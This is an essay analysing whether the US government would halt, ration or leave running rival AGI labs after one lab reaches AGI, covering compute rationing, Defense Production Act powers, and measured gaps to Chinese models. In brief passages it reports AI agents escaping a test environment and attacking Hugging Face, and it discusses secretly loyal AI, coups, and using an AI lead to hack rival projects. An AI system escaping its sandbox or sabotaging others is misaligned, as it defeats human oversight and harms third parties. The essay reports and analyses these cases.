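In the running example, the domestic rivals are expected to reach AGI in month three, counting from the day the leader does, and the Chinese lab, which no US rule binds, in month six. The calculations below use invented slowdowns and ignore the possibility that AGI speeds up the leader's research.

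Suppose Washington imposes the same security and reporting rules on all three US labs in month zero, and the rules cut their speed by a quarter. The rivals then need four months instead of three to reach AGI, which still puts them two months ahead of the Chinese lab. They would lose their whole lead only if the rules halved their speed.

Acting earlier would give up more of the lead over China. If the same rules start when the leader has six months of work left, the leader will need eight months to finish, and the domestic rivals, with nine months of work left, will need twelve. The Chinese lab, which the rules don't slow, has twelve months of work left and finishes at the same time as the domestic rivals. The leader's lead over China shrinks from six months to four, while its lead over the domestic rivals grows from three to four. Officials who worry mainly about China would want lighter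 rules, or would offer the labs chips and power to make up the lost time.

Identical rules can also affect labs unequally. A secure data centre may cost a small lab nearly as much as it costs a large one, so requiring one could delay the large lab by weeks but leave the small lab unable to afford a frontier training run.

Controls triggered by capability, such as the rule on training and deployment that Amodei proposed, apply to the leader first. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its rivals, and every US lab that reaches AGI must stop further training for two months while it proves that its safeguards work. The leader stops when it reaches AGI and resumes in month two. When the rivals reach AGI in month three, the leader is only one month of work ahead. The rivals must then also stop, and by the time they resume in month five, the leader has regained its three-month lead.

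A four-month stop would let the leader's US rivals catch up. They would reach AGI in month three, while the leader was still waiting, and all three US labs would be equally advanced for the next month. The Chinese lab would reach AGI in month six, a month before the US rivals could resume, and would not stop. The US rivals might also get through their reviews faster, because the examiners would have learned from the leader's case.

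These figures assume a stop to training. If the rule covered only release, the leader would lose customers but could still use AGI for its own research, and its lead might grow. The White House has already put pressure on one company over release. In spring 2026 it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A rule that also stopped the leader from using its best model internally would remove most of the benefit of being first.

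A capability rule could also restrict rivals more than the leader. If officials judged training runs by what they were likely to produce, they could block a rival's final run before the rival had AGI. A rival with weaker safeguards than the leader might need more than three months to satisfy the examiners, which would amount to a halt even though the law applied to every company.

Rationing compute might halt a rival without an order to stop, if the government moved enough of it. Convergence's list includes a central body that would oversee and approve large allocations. Suppose each of the three US labs has the same amount of compute, and progress is proportional to it. If the government transfers half of each rival's compute to the leader, the leader's compute doubles and the rivals need six months for their last three months of work, so they finish at the same time as the Chinese lab.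 If the government transfers four-fifths, they need fifteen months. A real rival might have to give up sooner, because a frontier training run needs many chips working together.

Outsiders might not notice such a halt for months. New chips would arrive late, or a cloud company would say it had to serve a government contract first. Labs that rent their data centres would be especially vulnerable.

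A government that owned shares in the leading developer would have another reason to favour it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may become less willing to challenge the company's anti-competitive conduct. He wants any public stake to come without special powers to protect the company from competitors. Without that limit, officials allocating scarce chips would also affect the value of the government's own investment.

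Rationing could therefore produce the outcome that the takeover forecast predicts. A government that kept giving the leader priority could end up with one working AGI project without deciding to close the others. The forecast that every lab would stay open is much more likely to be right if officials ration access to models than if they ration chips.

### Whether legal obstacles would hold in a crisis

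Seth Herd welcomed Convergence's account, but thought it overrated the difficulty of controlling labs and underrated governments' willingness to change or ignore laws when something seemed urgent. Herd adds in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) that legal systems in liberal democracies look solid in peacetime, but that in a perceived crisis the government "does what it wants". Another reader objected that the obstacles Convergence described were those to taking over a normal industry, and expected a government that became very concerned about superintelligence to work out the legal and economic problems.

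If a government can get its way with a visit or a phone call, it has less need to own or close any lab, so the point about easy control supports the forecast that rivals would survive. Events in 2026 support Herd. Sources at top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and the labs saw partnership as a way to avoid more draconian steps. The government also restricted access to Fable 5, even though, according to The Cairo Review, it was unclear who had the authority to decide on a model's release.

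Herd's point about ignoring the law is more threatening to the rivals, because lawsuits and compensation claims would no longer protect them. The precedents are mixed. Convergence cites the government's role in running the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and its majority stake in General Motors in 2009. Those companies were in deep financial trouble and needed public support, whereas a lab with $81 billion in new capital could afford to fight. More recent cases fit Herd's view better, although buying shares in a company is far less drastic than closing it. The US government now owns stakes in 40 companies, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes them as bids for control, unlike past bailouts.

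The Pentagon dispute suggests that a government's own needs may restrain it more than the law does. Platformer reports that officials designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and defended the designation in court, while other officials tried to get around it so that agencies could use the company's models. Closing a rival whose systems were already running inside federal agencies would create the same conflict on a larger scale.

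Even an administration that ignored every legal limit would still need a reason to close the rivals.

Convergence's researchers expected government involvement to grow over two to five years, with officials trying many policy tools. They thought a jump from ordinary regulation to full nationalisation within a couple of months was possible but unlikely.

This is a reasonable account of the years before AGI, but the domestic rivals in the example would need only three months to catch up. What happened to them would depend mostly on the controls already in force when the leader succeeded. If the US government had only voluntary testing agreements, its quickest option would be to ask both companies to pause their final training runs. They might well agree to avoid stricter measures. Their compliance would count as control, but a three-month pause would be very hard to distinguish from a halt.

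## The prediction that the government would leave rivals running

In the running example, both domestic rivals will have AGI if the US government does nothing for three months, so this prediction could come true by default more easily than the other two. Officials might leave the rivals running because they value competition, can't stop the rivals, or want them as a check on the leader. Their motive affects how long they would hold back, since officials who believed in competition might never intervene, while those who were merely unprepared would do so as soon as they could.

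### Officials who value competition

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argues that companies learn by trial and error which ideas, business models and technologies work, and that political control would replace this process with decisions by officials. If the government part-owned AI systems, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He therefore objects to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as outright ownership, and prefers broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation.

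Closing the two rivals would be an extreme case of what he opposes. Officials would be betting on one company's methods because it finished three months earlier, although a rival's system might prove cheaper or safer. They would also close two of the companies whose competition, on this view, gave the country its lead over China. The Trump administration has long favoured light-touch regulation in the hope that innovation would keep the United States ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

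But Thierer wrote because he saw Washington moving the other way. He cites reports that senior administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or a portion of profits. Taking shares in several labs would be far less drastic than closing any of them, but the reported talks show that officials' faith in free markets has limits.

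AGI would also weaken the argument itself. Letting several companies try makes sense while officials don't know which will succeed, but that reason disappears once one of them has AGI. Officials could still want competition for lower prices and better products, but an administration that thought it was about to lose its lead to China might well give up those commercial benefits to get the rivals' chips.

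### Officials who can't stop the rivals

Officials may not know there is anything to respond to. The think tank IFP wrote in August 2026 that policymakers were "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast the pace" of the automation of AI research. The evidence available that month was mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

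IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. That budget would be about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its stock market debut.

A lab that used AGI only for its own research would be especially hard to detect. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes from the outside. In the first weeks after AGI, senior officials would also be busy with the leading developer, the armed forces and China, and could easily put off dealing with the companies in second and third place.

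If the government tried to close a rival, the rival would fight. It could lobby Congress, mobilise its customers and investors, and go to court. A court order suspending the closure for three months would give it enough time to reach AGI, even if it later lost the case. Federal agencies that used its models would probably take its side, as some did when the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic.

This argument gives more reason to expect the government to delay than to leave rivals running indefinitely. Officials may also find out more than they could in the past, because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with employee-level access. If the evaluators could report to the government, officials might learn about AGI within days.

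A poorly informed government might also do something drastic. IFP warns that if serious harms began to appear, public pressure could lead to badly designed or draconian measures, and gives a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Officials could impose such a ban without defining AGI or understanding any model. The ban might hurt the rivals more than the leader, since the rivals would still need chips for their final training runs. The government's ignorance would therefore do little to keep rivals running after a visible disaster, though it would help them most if AGI arrived quietly.

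### Rivals as a check on the leader

A government could also want the rivals to survive. A second supplier would give it bargaining power, and rivals could protect it from a leader that kept its best systems to itself. IFP worries that automated research inside a leading company would widen the gap between its internal models and its public ones, giving the company a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. Engineers at rivals with similar systems would be able to tell officials what the leader's AI could do.

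The most detailed case for having several projects is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They consider how merging the Western projects would affect races between developers, the concentration of power and security against theft.

Merging the labs would end the race between them, but Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it seems. Regulation could restrain a race between separate companies, and teams inside a merged project might still compete. Competition can also make companies safer by giving them reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

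Dario Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself.

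A merger could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling American chips should speed up the merged project, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down later, when its AI was becoming dangerous. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. China might respond by centralising its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the United States did, or by trying to hold the American project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was.

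Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any of several competing ones, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker AI. It would also be more closely tied to the government, because the president can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in three.

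All of this would make a coup easier. A small group could keep the most advanced systems for itself, or secretly train them to be loyal to a particular person, and fewer independent experts would be able to find out. A government could try to prevent this by letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by restricting the project's right to make money or lobby politicians. But officials could reverse those policies far more easily than they could recreate a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

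A single project would have fewer systems for thieves to break into and better access to government protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might start earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead secure several projects, or set high security standards and leave the companies to pay to meet them. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to protect models from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

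Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising development in one project would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They allow that only a single project might be secure enough, or that regulation might fail to restrain a race between companies. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project, if it seemed likely to be more careful. They think designing projects well matters more than how many there are.

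They argue more firmly that centralisation is not inevitable, because rising training costs would reduce the number of projects but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to train and the whole market brings in $250 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would earn $125 billion each and cover their costs, but three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money. On these invented figures, one of the three US labs in the example would have to close even if the government left them all alone, though this would probably take longer than three months.

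Governments might not act on the danger Hadshar and Davidson describe, because it mostly threatens people outside the project. A president who controlled the only AGI project would gain power from it, so he would have much less reason to fear that situation than Congress, the courts, the opposition or the public would. Their argument is a reason to expect restraint only if those people can influence the decision, or if the president sees the company itself as the threat.

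Even then, he could deal with the threat by taking control of the leading developer. Forethought gives a reason to do so in its later note on AGI and world government: a chief executive with AGI could outwit or collude with his board and become a de facto dictator. Once officials controlled the leading developer, they would no longer need its competitors to restrain it, though they might still want them as suppliers.

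The rivals would also have to stay close to the leader to be much of a check on it. If AGI sped up the leader's research enough, a company three months behind could soon be outclassed. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. A government that wanted strong rivals might therefore have to impose strict controls on the leader. That would be closer to the forecast of binding controls on every lab than to leaving companies alone.

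### From recommendation to forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, also want more than one developer to survive. Axios' *First look* reports that their July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power among more companies and countries. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Several companies in several countries would then develop AI gradually, over perhaps a decade instead of one year. They would be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

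Unlike the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the new proposal would let trailing companies keep operating. But all companies, including the leader, would have to work slowly and under inspection.

Thierer, Hadshar and Davidson, and the AI Futures Project mainly argue about what governments should do. Hadshar and Davidson do predict that centralisation isn't inevitable, but that is a much weaker claim than predicting that it won't happen. Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending what would be good is worthwhile even if the audience probably won't listen.

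Their arguments could still affect what happens. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, so writing of this kind reaches people who might take part in the decision. Officials in a hurry also tend to use existing plans. If a workable plan for supervising three labs existed when the leader reached AGI, closing two of them would look less necessary. Members of Congress who opposed a merger could use the warnings about coups to resist it.

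That influence could also hurt the rivals. The scenario Vance read describes in detail how a president could shut down trailing companies, and a reader worried about China might find that more useful than a plan for slowing down until 2040.

### Rivals that stop by choice

A lagging lab could also stop without a government order. OpenAI promised to do so in its April 2018 Charter, according to Willison (2026). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

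The clause was still in the published Charter in late June 2026, but its legal force is weak. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. The agreement requires 21 days' notice of certain changes, such as a change of control, but not of changes to the Charter. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), critics of the restructuring welcomed the renewed promise but added that it would legally bind the for-profit company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it was not.

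Altman's *Our principles* (2026) leaves out OpenAI's earlier promise to step aside. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to give up its own project. He also promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which would give OpenAI a respectable reason to keep competing with a leader that had AGI.

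The wording also leaves OpenAI to decide whether the leader is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Because the suggested trigger comes up to two years before AGI, a lagging OpenAI that was still competing when the leader succeeded would probably have already decided that the clause didn't apply. If OpenAI did honour the promise, its staff and chips might go to the leader, which would consolidate the two projects without a government order. The other domestic rival would have no obligation to do the same.

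In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out his three steps:

1. Each lab takes in independent evaluators, who can examine its systems, training and safety practices much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to development. A model that showed a dangerous ability might have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could train it further.
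3. Democratic and authoritarian governments agree on limits that each side can verify.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. But none of this would necessarily stop a company in second place. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Halving the rivals' speed would give officials three more months to decide what to do about them, but would use up the rivals' lead over the Chinese lab. An agreement would halt a rival only if its model failed a required test and the company honoured the result.

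Rivals would have good reasons to keep going. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. This pattern ends if the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is restricted. The New Indian Express applies this to China, but an American company three months from AGI would be similarly tempted to sprint.

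Such an agreement could also be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and Holland & Knight doubts that a safety motive would make an agreement legal if its only purpose was to slow production. Amodei therefore wants government mediation or an antitrust waiver, so this form of voluntary restraint would need official help. Altman said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for an exemption, and a company that slows down on its own avoids the antitrust problem.

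Critics suspect that the plan would mainly help the companies already in front. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would write the rules for everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the costs of regulation would crush newer competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The critics may be misjudging Amodei's motives, but their suspicion would make a lagging company less willing to trust an agreement the leader had designed.

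Labs have sometimes stopped work voluntarily. Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI paused a form of training after about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies acted because of concerns about their own systems, not because a competitor was ahead.

Amodei wrote that the most effective method would be to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation would also cover "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The legislation he has proposed, summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), could also block internal training. A company that expected to have AGI in three months would have more reason than almost any other to get the government to use that power.

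## How far behind rivals are and whether the gap would matter

In the running example, the two domestic rivals are three months behind the leader and the Chinese lab is six months behind. Both figures are reasonable given published measurements, but those measurements compare released models, and a government would care at least as much about unreleased ones. How much a gap of a few months matters also depends on how much AGI speeds up the leader's research.

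### The gap between US companies

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

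The company in second place isn't necessarily seven weeks behind, because a new leading model can come from the company already in front. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of the changes were close to ties. These figures are consistent with a lag between US companies of anywhere from a few weeks to six months, and with Amodei's remark that a few months usually separate them.

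A long lead can disappear. OpenAI led for nearly a year with GPT-4 but still lost first place, at a time when AI systems could do little of the research themselves.

### The gap to Chinese and open-weight models

Every model to lead Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

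The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure. In May 2026 it estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI looks at which questions each model answers correctly, and from this it estimates both the models' ability and the questions' difficulty. It later tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched a US model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking.

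Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is also relevant. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

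The longer figure is probably more accurate. The average gap in scores was eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap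 of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

A Chinese release that month seemed to narrow the gap further. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building website interfaces. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

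Government testers got a different result a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, against step 28.5 for the best US models. It was also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and never took full control of the target, while the best US models did so in 20 cases on average. A model can evidently match the frontier at one kind of work and be far behind at another, and officials worried about weapons would care more about hacking than about websites.

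The estimates have since moved further apart. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence wrote on 5 October that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind in benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese. A percentage on a test doesn't convert into months, and near the top of a scale a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability.

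Eleven days later Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese labs to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and US companies had made their models harder to copy.

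Six months is therefore a fair middle estimate for the Chinese lab in the example, and anything from four to nine is plausible.

### Why public scores can mislead

Companies don't always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons or to hide their progress from competitors. Epoch's index can't include a model that lacks enough public results. If the leader used AGI internally for three months before anyone outside could test it, two US companies would look equally advanced to outsiders when one was three months ahead. Outsiders can also overestimate the gap, since a company that appears to be behind may have an unreleased model as good as the leader's.

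Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the US frontier. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, estimated the gap at eight months. *How far behind are open models* compares two entirely separate sets of benchmarks and finds that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because private testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance.

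A third distortion comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 caught up in some areas but not in hacking. Chinese labs dispute that they rely on the practice. If they do, the lag between released models is a poor measure of how long they would need to reach AGI alone. A lab can only distil a model it can query, so a leader that kept its AGI private would prevent rivals from distilling it. The lag could then grow well beyond six months even if the quality of Chinese research did not decline.

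### What happens to the lead after AGI

Suppose a rival is *L* months behind when the leader reaches AGI, and AGI makes the leader's research *s* times as fast. The rival reaches AGI *L* months later. By then the leader is ahead by an amount of progress that would have taken it *s* × *L* months at its old pace.

| Rival's lag | Lead if AGI does not speed up research (*s* = 1) | Lead if *s* = 2 | Lead if *s* = 10 |
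|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the domestic rivals) | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| 6 months (the Chinese lab) | 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 90 months |

Epoch's index gives a rough idea of what these leads would mean. With *s* = 2, a rival four months behind would trail by eight months of progress at the recent rate, or about nine points. That is slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its GPT-5.5, so the leader would be a model generation ahead, which is an ordinary commercial advantage. With *s* = 10, the same rival would trail by forty months of progress, or about 47 points. GPT-4, from March 2023, is only about 35 points below the model in first place in June 2026, so the rival's new AGI would look as weak to the leader as GPT-4 looks to a developer today, or weaker.

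*AI 2027* assumes that other companies are three to nine months behind its fictional leader. At the 25-fold speed-up it imagines for August 2027, the leader would be six to 19 years ahead.

The calculation holds *s* constant. If each improvement in AI made research faster, the lead would be larger. A leader that worked at 10 times the old pace for two months and 20 times for the next two would be 60 months ahead of a rival with a four-month lag, instead of the 40 months that a constant tenfold pace would give.

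When the rival reaches AGI and has as many chips as the leader, it speeds up too. If *s* is constant, it still reaches every later milestone four months after the leader, but the leader now makes far more progress in four months.

Theft would change the result most. If the rival stole the leader's original AGI one month after the leader built it, the leader would be ten months ahead at *s* = 10, not 40. If it stole the newest version, it would have an equally good model at once. But a rival with far fewer chips could run fewer copies and experiments, and might only double the speed of its research. If so, the leader's advantage would grow each month by eight months of progress at the pre-AGI pace.

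Learning from the leader would shorten the lag by less. Suppose published research, distillation and the rival's own nearly finished models let the rival work at twice its old pace. It would reach AGI in two months instead of four, and the leader would be 20 months ahead by then. A shortage of compute would lengthen the lag. If a government took half the rival's chips on the day the leader reached AGI, and the rival's research slowed in proportion, the rival would need eight months to reach AGI and would be 80 months behind by then.

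### How much AGI would speed up research

Nobody knows the value of *s*, and the evidence from late 2026 is about AI systems that automate only part of the work.

AI is doing a growing share of AI research. IFP reports that Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers an open problem in AI safety and five to seven days to work on it. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the researchers. In a simple forecast, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028 for full automation, though both companies stand to gain from the claim.

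The parts of research that AI can't speed up limit how much automation accelerates the whole. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time. AGI could by definition do nearly all of the thinking, but researchers also wait for experiments, which take chips and time however clever the experimenter is. Progress may also get harder, in which case faster research might only keep the old trend going. IFP considers it possible that even full automation would only sustain that trend, for instance because data runs short or because skill at problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to messier work.

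So far there is little sign of acceleration outside Anthropic's own tests of its Mythos models. The frontier of Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since late 2024. This is weak evidence about *s*, because points on the index are not a natural unit of research and AI's contribution could be growing even while the line stays straight. Still, the trend fits a small effect better than a large one, and anyone who expects *s* = 10 has to expect a sharp change between today's systems and AGI.

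Forethought considers such a change fairly likely but admits that nobody knows how fast it would be. It says that whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much the leader relies on outsiders. A project that needs another country's chip factories is in a weaker position than its research lead suggests. Other governments could threaten to cut off supplies or go to war unless the leader shared its model weights.

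Time also limits what a leader could do with its new ideas. At *s* = 10, a leader four months ahead of its rival would have 40 months of new ideas but only four months to use them. That is very little time to build a weapons factory or an army of robots, but plenty to break into computer networks, which needs only software. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive in hacking or sabotaging rival projects long before it was decisive on a battlefield. It could also be decisive if AGI found a way to make building things much faster, which Forethought thinks plausible but calls speculative.

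### What the gap does to the motive for a halt

If *s* is close to 1, AGI gives the leader an advantage of a few months, and the race continues much as before. Officials would have little reason to close the two domestic rivals to protect such a small lead, and one of those rivals might overtake the leader anyway. They would do better to keep all three companies in case one of them goes wrong.

If *s* is very large, the rivals might stop mattering as competitors. At *s* = 10, the leader is 60 months ahead when the Chinese lab reaches AGI, and the president hardly needs to give the leader its domestic rivals' chips to keep it ahead. The wish to win the race is strongest at intermediate values of *s*, where the lead is valuable but insecure. It is also strong when officials can't tell which case they are in, as they probably couldn't in the first weeks. Taking the rivals' chips might then seem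 a worthwhile precaution.

Officials may not judge by the measured lag at all. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a bigger lead was always better. She argues that the decision depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks, and that many of the perceptions are wrong. If so, officials might feel they needed every American chip in one place even with a nine-month lead.

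A large lead would not remove the reason to fear what rivals might build, because a system's danger depends on what it can do, not on how far it trails the best one. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which GLM-5.3, though six or seven months behind the frontier in hacking, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Likewise, a rival's first AGI would be as capable as the leader's first AGI, even if it arrived 30 months later.

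A lead helps only if the leader can use it to improve defences. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. This works fairly well for software, where AI can both find and repair flaws, but badly where attack is easier than defence. For example, IFP says a country might not be able to develop and distribute a countermeasure to an engineered virus in time. If officials believed that AGI made such a weapon easy to design, a large lead would not reassure them, and they would have a strong reason to halt every project they could reach.

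A halt would still give the government time only until a project beyond its reach caught up. In the example, closing the two domestic rivals would extend the period with a single AGI developer from three months to six, when the Chinese lab reaches AGI. The closure would add one month if the Chinese lab were four months behind, and six if it were nine months behind.

How far China lags therefore affects the two motives in opposite ways. If China is close behind, the rivals' chips are more valuable to the leader, but closing the rivals would do almost nothing to prevent the spread of AGI. If China is far behind, the leader can manage without the chips, but a halt at home would keep AGI in one place for longer. An administration that wanted to halt the leader's domestic rivals could find a reason in either case.

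## What US law would allow

No US statute lets the president stop a company from training an AI model on the grounds that a competitor already has AGI. The president would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Most such laws cover exports, government contracts or dealings with foreigners, and a company training a model on its own chips may not be doing any of these. The Defense Production Act comes closest, because the president could use it to take away the company's chips.

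### Taking a rival's chips under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the act gives the president two powers over private companies, priorities and allocations. Under the priorities power, the government puts a rating on a contract, and the supplier has to accept the contract and fill it ahead of other work. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year.

If, in month zero of the running example, the Pentagon placed a rated order with a cloud company for most of the chips that a domestic rival rents, the cloud company would have to serve the Pentagon first. The rival's final training run would wait, even though the order didn't mention the rival. Ratings also pass down the supply chain, so if the leader held a rated defence contract, it could place its own rated orders with cloud companies and chipmakers.

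A supplier has few grounds for refusing an order. It can decline to provide something it doesn't supply, which might protect a rival that owns its data centres and doesn't rent them out. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to $10,000 in fines, a year in prison, or both. The act also shields a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break other contracts, so a cloud company would have little reason to resist an order on a customer's behalf.

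Allocation orders come closer to a halt than any other power in current US law. Under the Commerce Department's rules, they can reserve a supplier's capacity, limit how much of something goes to a particular use, or direct a company to stop making a product or using a facility. Taken literally, these rules could let officials forbid a rival to use its own data centre for training.

In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that their miners and machinery would move to metals the war effort needed more. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had closed the mines without taking possession of them. Closing the second-place AI company to free its chips for the leader would follow the same pattern. But the mines were closed during a world war, under an order that covered much of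 an industry, and presidents have hardly used their power to allocate resources since the Korean War. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency did use it to keep masks and gloves in the country. Ordering one company to stop work so that a competitor can use its computers would go much further.

The president's motive would affect his legal position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he could divert chips from the civilian market only if he found that they were scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt normal supply. Those findings would be easier to justify if he wanted the rivals' chips for the leader in a race with China than if he simply thought a second AGI would be dangerous. Title I exists to get the country things it needs for defence, and taking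 chips only to leave them idle would not serve that purpose.
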